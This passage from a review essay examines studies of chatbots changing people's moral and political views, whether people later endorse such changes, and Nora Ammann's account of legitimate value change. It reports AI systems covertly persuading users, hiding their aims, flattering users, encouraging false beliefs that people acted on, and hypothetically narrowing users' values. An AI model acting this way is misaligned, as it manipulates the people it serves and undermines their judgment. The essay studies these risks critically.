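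Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rules chatbot had higher rules scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had talked to the consequences chatbot had higher consequences scores (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 for rules and 0.73 for consequences. The drop for rules was about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

Everyone in this study talked to a chatbot. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so we can tell that it mattered which one they got, but without a group that didn't talk to one, we can't tell how far either chatbot moved people from the views they would otherwise have held. All three rounds also used the same dilemmas. Someone who still gave the chatbot's answer after two weeks may have adopted its general outlook, remembered one good argument about one case, or wanted to be consistent with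 her last answer. New dilemmas in the final round would have better tested whether people had adopted the chatbot's outlook.

A second study, of 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rules chatbot had higher rules scores (d = 0.77) and lower consequences scores (d = −0.75). The other chatbot raised consequences scores (d = 0.67) and left rules scores about the same. So each chatbot had its own effect, but this study had no follow-up to show whether the effects lasted.

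Participants then rated 11 proposed policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rules chatbot, by raising rules scores, lowered agreement with ten of them and willingness to vote for all 11. The policies included free choice on abortion, a ban on private gun ownership, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists, so the drop in support wasn't a shift to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about rules prefer to leave the law as it is because they don't want to take part in a possible wrong. They found no such effect for the other chatbot, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about which policies have the best ones.

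The policy estimates are less secure than the effects on the scores, because each is a product of two numbers:

indirect effect = chatbot's effect on rules scores × link between rules scores and support for the policy

For abortion, the rules chatbot raised rules scores by 0.63 units, and the estimated indirect effect on agreement was −0.52 points on a seven-point scale. This implies that people whose rules scores were one unit higher rated their agreement with the policy about 0.8 points lower. Random assignment makes the 0.63 figure trustworthy but not the 0.8 figure, because religious people, for example, may score higher on rules and also oppose abortion for reasons the chatbot did not address.

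### Pushing ratings towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that hid its aim. They asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly.

Participants discussed four of the acts with the chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they chatted with a neutral bot about a harmless topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

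The persuasive chatbot's instructions depended on the first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5, and chose at random if it was exactly 5. These are the average ratings for the 26 people who had conversations in both directions and also came back:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for severity | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
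| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral bot, harmless topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and that the effect sizes even grew. But choosing the direction based on the first rating can introduce regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Suppose Maria's settled view is that the manager deserves a 5, but on any given day she is equally likely to say 3 or 7. If she says 7, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if she says 3, it argues for severity. Two weeks later, her rating will average 5 either way, so she will seem to have moved two points in the chatbot's direction even if it had no influence on her. The neutral conversations in the table can't reveal this problem because they combine high and low first ratings, whose shifts back toward the average cancel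 out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the acts that people hadn't discussed into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither set's ratings changed detectably during the five-minute chat, but the ratings of the discussed acts did, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence of lasting persuasion. But if the ratings of undiscussed acts were catching up, the difference between the two sets was shrinking. To see how much of the effect survived, we would need to compare the change from first to last rating in each set, and they don't report that comparison. The apparent growth of the effect is therefore probably regression to the mean,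 at least in part.

Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. If thinking about an issue for five minutes tends to make people less extreme, a discussion without persuasion could have had a similar effect. Choosing the direction of argument at random would have solved both problems.

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral bots about equally convincing and likable. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the influence, but the study didn't directly ask participants whether either bot had tried to change anyone's mind. It is also unclear what participants meant by calling a chat about cats convincing. Still, the result suggests that an AI developer couldn't identify the conversations that change people's moral views just by asking users how convincing those conversations were.

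### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A much larger trial found almost no effect from covert persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

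The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The main explanation can't be that moral dilemmas are easier to influence than economic policy, because the open conversation had a large effect on views of the same policy that eight weeks of covert argument had hardly changed. People do change their answers to dilemmas easily, though. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that about half of the ratings changed within a week without any persuasion.

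Secrecy can't either, since Teng and colleagues' chatbot also hid its aim. Secrecy may even make a conversation more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a campaign's chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved participants' views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale if they saw no label, and by 13.1 points if a label told them they were talking to an AI. The shift was 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

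However, *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that warning people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Perhaps people object less to an AI that tries to persuade them than to one instructed to hide the attempt.

The most likely explanation for the difference is how much argument people encountered. Each participant in the April experiments had to discuss the case, whereas the covert chatbot could argue about the policy only if its user mentioned it. If a full argument moves people by 21 points but only one user in 20 encounters one, the average shift will be about 1 point. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey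 experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because nobody has to have an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot.

The covert chatbot may also have argued less forcefully to avoid being discovered. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear persuasive effect when models were told to argue for a side, but no detectable effect when the same models only gave information.

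This is reassuring about occasional political remarks from a general-purpose chatbot, but less so about personal moral questions, because people raise those themselves. A woman who asks whether she should forgive her sister, for example, gives the chatbot an immediate opportunity to influence her, while the covert chatbot had to wait for one.

### Expert persuaders and fading effects

In full conversations, AI can be more persuasive than trained humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policies by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. It also had more than three times the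 canvassers' effect on donations to Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and compared with those who had an unrelated chat, they gave an average of about 21p more after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

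Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of the claims were false. So a person could sincerely say she had learned a lot from the conversation and approve of her new view, even though much of what she had learned was wrong.

These conversations were in text between strangers, which may have put the canvassers, who usually work face to face, at a disadvantage. Participants also didn't know whether their partner was an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI. Many saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another study in which believing one was talking to an AI made little difference, so it isn't clear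 how general the effect is.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The initial 12.9-point shift in the AI group had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither group's effect on donations was still detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after a month.

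The change in responses to moral dilemmas seen after two weeks went beyond momentary compliance, but it may still fade as the Dallas voters' new policy views did. If so, Lyu and colleagues are wrong to treat two weeks as evidence of deep internalisation.

A chatbot that people use every day could repeat its arguments before their effects fade. None of these experiments tested repeated full arguments, and the eight-week trial can't substitute for such a test because its covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up.

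### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can influence its users' views without being asked for an opinion. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions, some of them with an AI that suggested sentence endings favouring one side. Afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant were closer to that side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, both of which are moral questions as much as political ones.

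Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed attitudes more than reading a ready-made list of arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, which can lead them to believe it. For example, someone who accepts three suggested sentences against the death penalty may read them back as their own opinion.

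The researchers also told some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but neither reduced the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This differs from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, perhaps because people who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can argue with it, while people finishing their own sentences have no obvious one to argue with.

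### Regret, and the question nobody asked

Records of ordinary use could show whether people come to regret such changes. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for cases in which users handed their moral judgments over to the AI. In some, the AI called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user valued.

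However, the regret Sharma and colleagues found was about messages the AI had drafted. They also found people who acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, but no clear case of someone who adopted a distorted value judgment and later regretted it.

That doesn't show such cases are rare. A user who sends her boyfriend an AI-written message may know from his reply within an hour that it was a mistake. But if she accepts the AI's view that loyalty to a difficult partner is weakness, she may leave him and never discuss it with the AI again. She may also have no regrets, because she now judges the decision by the standard the AI gave her.

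Experiments could reveal more about whether people endorse changes in their moral views, because researchers know what each participant thought beforehand and what the chatbot was instructed to do. Teng and colleagues could have shown participants the chatbot's instructions and their own ratings from before and after the conversation, then asked which rating they stood by and whether they were glad to have changed it. None of these trials reports asking for this kind of informed endorsement.

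Some studies came close. Participants who learned afterwards that the writing assistant was biased kept their shifted attitudes, but this may be because they found its suggestions persuasive or no longer remembered thinking otherwise. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that corrections could undo conspiracy beliefs that an AI had encouraged. People may drop a false belief when they see evidence against it, but there is no equivalent correction for a new view about loyalty.

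Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people whether they approved of the campaign, but not whether they approved of their own change of opinion. People who had seen the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who had seen only the AI label did, but they still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Some of them may have resented the method but been glad of their new opinion.

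## Which changes do people later endorse, and what does their endorsement show?

Suppose a woman supported the death penalty at 25 and opposes it at 45. To find out whether she endorses the change, someone would have to remind her of her old view and ask whether she is glad she changed her mind. Pollsters and psychologists often ask people whether their views have changed, and sometimes why, but they seem to have almost never asked whether people are glad of the change.

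YouGov's *Changing Your Mind* (2022) asked 1,000 American adults whether they had ever changed their minds on each of eleven issues. A third had done so on the death penalty, 29% on same-sex marriage and 27% on abortion. Of those who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage, 68% had become more liberal. Of those who had changed their minds on abortion, 50% had become more liberal and 34% more conservative.

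In the same survey, 44% of respondents said it is generally good for people to change their minds on political issues, 6% said it is bad and half said it is neither. These answers don't show what people think of their own changes, because someone can value open-mindedness and still regret a view they once adopted.

The reasons people chose are a better clue to whether they endorse the change. On both abortion and same-sex marriage, 56% of those who had changed their minds credited insights gained as they matured, the most popular answer. Few people would describe a change they regretted in this way. However, the list of reasons was rather flattering. It included new facts, personal experiences and conversations, but not a wish to fit in or pressure from friends. Someone who had drifted along with her colleagues could have chosen "conversations" or "none of the above", and neither would have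 revealed much about why she changed her mind.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 American online workers on something closer to endorsing a change in advance. They described a future society of better educated, better informed and well-intentioned people that settles moral disagreements by some form of reflection, such as a long debate between experts. People generally favoured using the results to decide policy, even when told to assume that the results contradicted their own strong beliefs on issues such as abortion. But people can accept a law that they think is wrong, and a substantial share of the same people said that their view of abortion wouldn't change even if they changed their minds about whether a fetus is conscious.

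Experiments designed to change people's values could also show whether people endorse such changes. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reviewed 25 experiments on basic values, which generally succeeded, with small to medium effects. Most tried to make people care more about the welfare of others, probably because people regard such values as desirable. It would not have been very surprising if participants had approved of that change. A harder test would be whether people approve of coming to care more about wealth or obedience.

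### Patients treated against their will

Doctors sometimes detain patients who refuse treatment, and psychiatrists have studied for decades whether these patients later approve of having been detained. One defence of the practice is that patients will be thankful once they are better, which the psychiatrist Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory.

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested the theory at two American psychiatric hospitals. They interviewed 433 patients, about a third of whom were there involuntarily, within two days of admission and reached 62% of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 now said they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had thought they needed it changed their minds.

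Some of those 33 people may just have given a different answer on a different day, as people in the panel studies often did. But if the answers had only fluctuated, about as many people would have switched each way. In fact, 24 more people switched towards approval than away from it, which suggests a real shift. The share who thought they had needed hospital rose from 76% to 85%.

Among the involuntary patients who had at first denied needing hospital, however, 61% still denied it at the second interview. These are the people the theory is really about. Nor did the patients seem grateful for coercion. They reported as much of it as they had at admission, thought the process no fairer, and felt no better about it. (This also makes it unlikely that patients approved only because they were in a better mood, since a better mood should have improved those answers too.)

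Gardner and colleagues draw on an argument by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. If many patients later approve, this may show that doctors were right not to treat the original refusal as decisive. It doesn't show that the patients weren't coerced, or that they have forgiven anyone. One patient in England thought going to hospital had been right but detaining him there was unfair. Similarly, a man might be glad to have lost a prejudice and still resent the colleague who got him to drop it by humiliating him.

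Approval also varies a lot with place and time. In England, researchers interviewed 778 detained patients from 22 hospitals and found 396 of them again a year later. Of these, 40% thought their detention had been justified. Nobody knows what the other 382 thought, so the figure for everyone originally interviewed could be anywhere from about 20%, if all 382 disapproved, to about 69%, if they all approved. Half of the eligible patients never gave an interview.

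The English patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to think, a year later, that their detention had been justified. Decent treatment may make people more willing to accept having been detained, or some people may be easier to please both times.

A larger study covered hospitals in 11 European countries. One month after admission, the share of involuntary patients who thought their admission had been right ranged from 39% in Lithuania to 71% in Italy. After three months, it ranged from 46% in Sweden to 86% in Italy. Half of the patients were still in hospital after a month, and some may have thought that saying they approved would help them get out. But overall approval rose from 55% to 63% as patients left, and we would expect it to fall if they had said so only to get out. About 30% of the original patients were not interviewed at three months,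 so part of the rise could come from a change in who was surveyed.

In Ireland, researchers interviewed 68 involuntary patients again a year after discharge and found that the share who thought their admission had been necessary had fallen from 72% to 60%. That is a difference of only about eight people, but the researchers reached 84% of the original group, so dropout is a less likely explanation here than in England. A third of the patients had changed their minds, mostly towards disapproval. Approval can therefore be as temporary as the views it is about, and a single interview may overstate it.

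We should expect people to approve of changes in their values more often than patients approve of being detained for treatment, and we should trust their approval less. Suppose doctors detain a teacher during a psychotic episode, when she is about to lose her job and frighten her children. She cared about her job and children before she fell ill and still does when she recovers, so she can judge the detention by standards that the treatment didn't give her. Someone who has been talked into a new view of loyalty has no unchanged standard of loyalty to judge the change by.

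### Seeing a change as an improvement

People seem inclined to see moral improvement as a sign of who someone really is. The psychologists Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported this in 2014 after two experiments, with 130 and 201 people. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both experiments with 803 Americans, after publishing their plans.

In the first experiment, participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, such as a bad parent who became a good one, or the reverse. They said whether the change came from the person's "true self", from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. On average, they traced 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, but only 2.1 of the four bad ones. The pattern reversed for a story about a boss, where participants more often saw the true self in the change for the worse.

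The second experiment used changes that liberals and conservatives might judge differently. In some stories, a sexist came to believe in equality or a greedy person became generous. In others, an atheist became religious or an unpatriotic person became patriotic. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far the person's true self had emerged:

| Participants | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
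| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each tended to think a change reflected a person's true self when they shared the values the person had moved towards. The two groups differed less over changes towards liberal values, perhaps because conservatives like generosity too.

These judgments were about imaginary strangers, and people may judge themselves differently. But if they judge themselves the same way, a man who has become religious will feel that he had always been religious deep down, and if he had become an atheist instead, he would have felt the same about atheism. An AI system that asked him whether his new faith was "really him" would then learn little more than that he now holds it.

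People may see a change as smaller when they regard it as an improvement. Heiphetz et al. (2018) found that adults think a person changes more when a good moral belief gives way to a bad one, such as that hitting is fine, than when a bad belief gives way to a good one. Children between eight and ten didn't make this distinction.

When people look back on their lives, they often seem to find moral progress. In a review of this research, Stanley and De Brigard (2019) argue that memory helps people believe they are good, because people forget details of their own wrongdoing and attribute what they remember to an earlier self who has since changed.

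*I'm Not the Person I Used to Be* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2017) reports that, across its experiments, people judged their own older wrongs more harshly than their recent ones but showed no such pattern for wrongs others had done to them. In one experiment, 48 people had half an hour to recall lies they had told in the last ten years and another half hour to recall lies others had told them. They remembered 294 of the first kind and 232 of the second.

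This comparison helps answer the objection that people forget their trivial old lies and remember only the worst. If so, the old lies that others told them should also have seemed worse. But the comparison doesn't rule out that people really had improved. The participants in the experiment on lies were between 20 and 30, so some of their oldest lies dated from their early teens, and most people probably do behave better at 25 than at 15.

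An experiment by Wilson and Ross, which Stanley and De Brigard describe, is better evidence that motives play a part. People told to describe themselves favourably were more likely to mention an inferior past self than people told to be accurate. So a person who wants to look good, to herself or to an interviewer, has a reason to describe a change in her values as growth. All of this research concerns how people judge their past actions and traits, and approving of a change in one's moral views might work differently. But people naturally say "I used to be selfish about this" about an old opinion, so the two probably have something in common.

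People seem less eager for moral improvement beforehand. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports an earlier proposal, apparently by the psychologists Sun and Goodwin, that people are less inclined to change their moral traits than their other traits. Someone might wish to be more creative, for example, but feel that she is already kind enough. If people seldom want to become more moral but often believe they have done so, the changes they endorse beforehand will differ from those they endorse later, even when nobody has manipulated them. An AI system that allowed only the moral changes a person had asked for would therefore block some that she would later be glad of.

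### Defending a view one never held

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found that people sometimes endorse a moral view they rejected a few minutes earlier, without noticing the change. Later endorsement is supposed to show that a view is now the person's own, but this finding suggests it may not.

Researchers approached 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated statements about current controversies. One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale, even to fight terrorism. On the first page of the questionnaire, some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over their opposites. When participants folded the page over the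 back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, so when they turned back to the first page, the opposite statements appeared next to their original ratings. A woman who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenter asked participants to read out some of their answers, including two reversed ones, and explain them. People corrected just under half of the reversals, usually assuming they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unmistakably for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters who didn't know the original answers had to agree on which side a person was arguing for.

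Participants were slightly more likely to notice a reversal when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral convictions in general as strong did no better than others. Embarrassment is unlikely to explain all of the missed reversals, because the researchers tried to make corrections easy by setting no time limit and promising not to judge anyone.

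A more charitable explanation is that participants trusted the record and defended it with arguments they already knew. A person who sees her own rating on a page she filled in five minutes ago has good evidence that it reflects what she thinks. Many of the questions are also hard, and an intelligent person can see something to be said for both sides of an issue like mass surveillance. This explanation still leaves a problem for anyone who relies on endorsement, because a person can sincerely and coherently defend a view she reached only because the experimenters altered her form.

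The result also fits poorly with Haidt's idea that people sense at once what is wrong and find reasons later. Hall and colleagues point out that if this idea were right, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to the people who read them aloud.

In that experiment, the researchers explained the trick straight away. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited to explain it so they could see whether the new views would last. In their study, 140 people rated political statements about health care, education and the environment on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to give their reasons.

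Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same statements a few minutes later, 73% of their answers to these questions were on the opposite side from where they had started. After about a week, 41% still were, compared with 12% for questions where the tablet hadn't changed the answer.

The gap between 41% and 12% probably exaggerates the trick's effect. People tended to accept the alteration when they were less confident of their view, and such views might have changed anyway. Because the tablet altered answers at random, a fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those that people corrected. On a scale from 0 to 100, the altered answers moved further towards the false position than the others did, by about 13 points in the first few minutes and about 5 points after a week.

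Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. When people only confirmed their answers, the altered answers they accepted moved about 17 points further than the ones they corrected. When people also gave reasons, the difference was about 26 points. But people who have to explain an answer have more chance to notice that it is wrong, so the answers they still accept may be the ones they cared about least. Across all the altered answers, asking for reasons added only about 3 points, which could easily be chance. Strandberg and colleagues did find the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

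If the effect is real, asking someone to justify her new view could make her more attached to it. An AI system that asked a user "Why do you think this is better?" to check whether she endorsed a change might produce some of the endorsement it was trying to measure.

People can't approve or disapprove of a change in their views that they don't notice, and they are bad at noticing. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports a study that asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students read a one-sided article about the research, reported their current belief, and tried to recall their original one. Many of those who read an article against their own view changed their minds, and they tended to recall their original belief as closer to their new one than it had been. The more a student's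 belief had changed, the larger this error tended to be.

Whether spanking works is a factual question that most students had probably never thought about much, but Wolfe and Williams describe a similar result on a moral and political question. In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman had high-school students discuss whether to bus children between schools for racial integration. The students in each group agreed, except for one who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the opposite. The others moved towards that student's view, then recalled having held something close to it from the start. Such errors are a reason to doubt YouGov's finding that 73% of respondents had never changed their minds about abortion.

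The psychologist Ross offers a way to reconcile this with the evidence that people look back and see improvement, even though a person who thinks she always held her present view shouldn't think she has progressed. In this account, people reconstruct an old attitude rather than retrieve it from memory. They start from what they think now and adjust it according to whether they expect to have changed. Most people probably expect their opinion on busing to have been stable and their character to have improved since they were 15. Neither expectation gives them much reason to object to the view they have ended up with.

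### Judging by the new standard

Even a person with a perfect memory can judge a change in her values only by the values she has when someone asks her. If the change altered those values, she will tend to approve of it whether it came from a good argument or a clever trick, so her approval can't show which it was.

A woman who left her partner after accepting an AI's view that loyalty to him was weakness will naturally be glad to have overcome that loyalty. She would be glad whether the AI had helped her see that he was treating her badly or had flattered her into leaving a decent man who was going through a bad year, so her endorsement doesn't show which happened.

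In records of real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged. Some had filed official documents, ended relationships or moved house. Most of these people still expressed the belief and showed no sign of regret. The real proportion is unknown, because some may have had doubts later and not told Claude. But people who still hold a false belief see no reason to regret acting on it.

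Asking people beforehand doesn't avoid the problem, because they would still judge the change by the values they hold at the time. A racist of 20 might be disgusted to learn that he will marry a black woman at 40, but few people would think his disgust counts against the marriage. So the circularity argument shows that later approval is weak evidence, but not that the earlier view was right.

People don't always approve of a change, as they would if they always judged it by the standard it gave them. Most of the involuntary American patients who had denied needing hospital went on denying it. Some of the Irish patients approved at first but later stopped. Some people who let an AI write their messages later wished they had trusted their own intuition. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has acquired a very strong desire and hates it.

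These examples suggest that a change rarely alters everything a person could use to judge it. Addiction changes what a man wants without necessarily changing what he wants to want. Someone whose opinion of loyalty has changed may still have the same opinion of flattery, and can object if she discovers that the AI flattered her. The argument from circularity is strongest against a change that has also altered the person's view of how others may influence her. Alice's assistant may have altered her view of this when it soothed her worries, and a sect alters its members' view when it teaches them that doubt is a temptation.

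Still, approval is good evidence that a change was acceptable only if it is more common after acceptable changes than after unacceptable ones. It isn't enough that people are willing to withhold it. If victims of manipulation approved just as often as people who had heard a fair argument, their answers wouldn't help us distinguish the two kinds of change, however many people in each group complained.

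No study seems to compare people's approval after fair and unfair influence on their moral views. In the hospital interviews, though, among patients who had denied needing treatment, 72% of those who hadn't felt coerced later changed their minds, compared with 44% of those who had felt coerced. That is what we would expect if approval depends partly on how a change came about. But the comparison included only 63 people, and they weren't randomly assigned to coercion. The patients who felt coerced had probably objected more strongly to begin with.

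Disapproval usually deserves more weight than approval. The circularity would produce approval anyway, whereas a person who condemns the way she acquired a standard she now holds does so despite that standard's influence. Disapproval can still mislead. Within a year, 43% of the Irish patients were back in hospital, so some of those who had come to think their first admission unnecessary may have been ill again when they said so. A person may also resent having learned an uncomfortable truth. Someone who used to enjoy cheap clothes might wish she had never found out who makes them, without thinking that anyone wronged her by telling her.

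### What an informed answer adds

Informed endorsement, which a person gives after hearing what she used to think and what changed her mind, fixes some of these defects. She can compare her present view with an earlier one she had forgotten, and if she learns that a trick changed her mind, she can consider what she thinks of such tricks. Few changes alter all of a person's standards, so she can usually judge the change partly by standards it left intact.

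Suppose a man has come to support strict immigration limits after months of talking to a chatbot. Asked whether he is happy with his opinion, he says yes. Then he reads what he wrote a year ago about a refugee family on his street, and learns that the chatbot's owner had instructed it to bring up crimes by immigrants and never mention crimes by anyone else. He may still want strict limits. But he believed in hearing both sides before he held his current view on immigration, and he may now think the chatbot kept him from doing so. He couldn't have considered this when he was first asked, because he didn't know about the instructions.

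People should be asked separately whether they endorse their new opinion and whether they endorse the method that produced it, because they may want to keep the opinion while condemning the method. Some patients made this distinction when they came to think they had needed to be in hospital but felt no better about the coercion. If an interviewer asks only "Are you glad this happened?", some people will answer about the result and others about the process. A person might also abandon a good view because she is angry about where it came from. The man whose girlfriend secretly spoiled his steaks can be furious with her and still have sound reasons for not eating animals.

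The information has to be accurate. In the choice blindness experiments, people's views changed because someone showed them a false record of what they had thought. An AI system that keeps a history of its user's values, and shows her an extract whenever it asks if she approves of a change, could shift her views by getting the extract wrong. It could also mislead her with an accurate extract, by choosing an embarrassing old message over a thoughtful one. It would be safer to let her look through a record in her own words by herself. It would also be safer if someone with no stake in the answer questioned her more than once, and asked her to defend her view only after she had said whether she still held it.

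Telling people about the influence may do little by itself, as it did for the users of the biased writing assistant. Choice blindness experiments would be a good way to test whether also showing people their original answers helps. Hall and colleagues showed every participant how the trick worked and report that people were surprised and curious, but not which of the two opposite views they kept. Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick only after the last survey, so their figures show how long a change can last when people don't know about it.

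An informed answer can still be circular if the change went far enough. A system that treated approval as a condition to meet, rather than as evidence, would have a reason to make the change go further. Alice could hear the whole story and reply that she used to be a nervous wreck and is grateful for the change. She might be right, but her approval, however well informed, is no longer evidence of that. Someone would have to examine what the assistant did to her and whether she could have resisted it.

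## What separates a legitimate change from an illegitimate one?

To judge what the assistant did to Alice, we need to know which ways of changing a person's values are acceptable, and why. Nora Ammann discusses this question in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and a series of related essays, using the example of two people who come to love jazz.

Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend and dozes off, but he suspects there is something in the music he hasn't grasped. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and he comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and makes every member love it by using psychological techniques and drugs.

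Daniel and Elsa end up with the same harmless taste for jazz, so Ammann concludes that legitimacy depends on how a change came about. A change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs the process herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose.

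Ammann doesn't ask whether the new value is better, because a change of values also changes the standard the person would use to judge. Legitimacy can come in degrees. In a third example, a recommendation system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley never set out to love jazz, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive watching, but it had far less power than the cult. Ammann counts this case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

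Upbringing is a harder case for this account because a small child doesn't direct the process and can't leave it. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete theory, and names parenting and education as cases that still need work.

### Causing change and preventing it

One of the two risks Ammann sees from AI systems is that they will cause illegitimate changes. An assistant that has to guess what its user wants will guess better if he always wants the same thing. It might therefore improve its performance by narrowing his tastes until he asks for a burger and fries every night, even if nobody intended this.

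The other risk is that AI systems will prevent legitimate changes. George asks an assistant to suggest a hobby, and it chooses one that suits the values he already has, so he never tries anything that might have taught him to care about something new. Ammann builds on the philosopher Nguyen's account of how explicit measures narrow people's attention. A student who thinks of education as a grade average pays attention to whatever raises it and stops noticing whether she is curious, so she may never discover that her grades leave something out.

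George may be content, so it isn't obvious that anyone has harmed him. Ammann replies that a society which stopped people from exploring new pursuits would be oppressive, and that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to want room to change their minds. This argument is convincing for a society that blocks change, but an assistant that recommends chess to a chess player hasn't stopped him from taking up pottery. The harm becomes serious if George relies on the assistant for most of his choices.

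Keeping everyone's values as they are isn't possible. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, points out that people meet situations they have never considered and have to form a view. They may replace an old value, add a new one or refine one they have. For example, Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and later decided that it also ruled out other kinds of deception. An assistant that held her to her first definition might help her write a technically true but misleading email that she would now be ashamed of.

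### Pills, contracts and bridges

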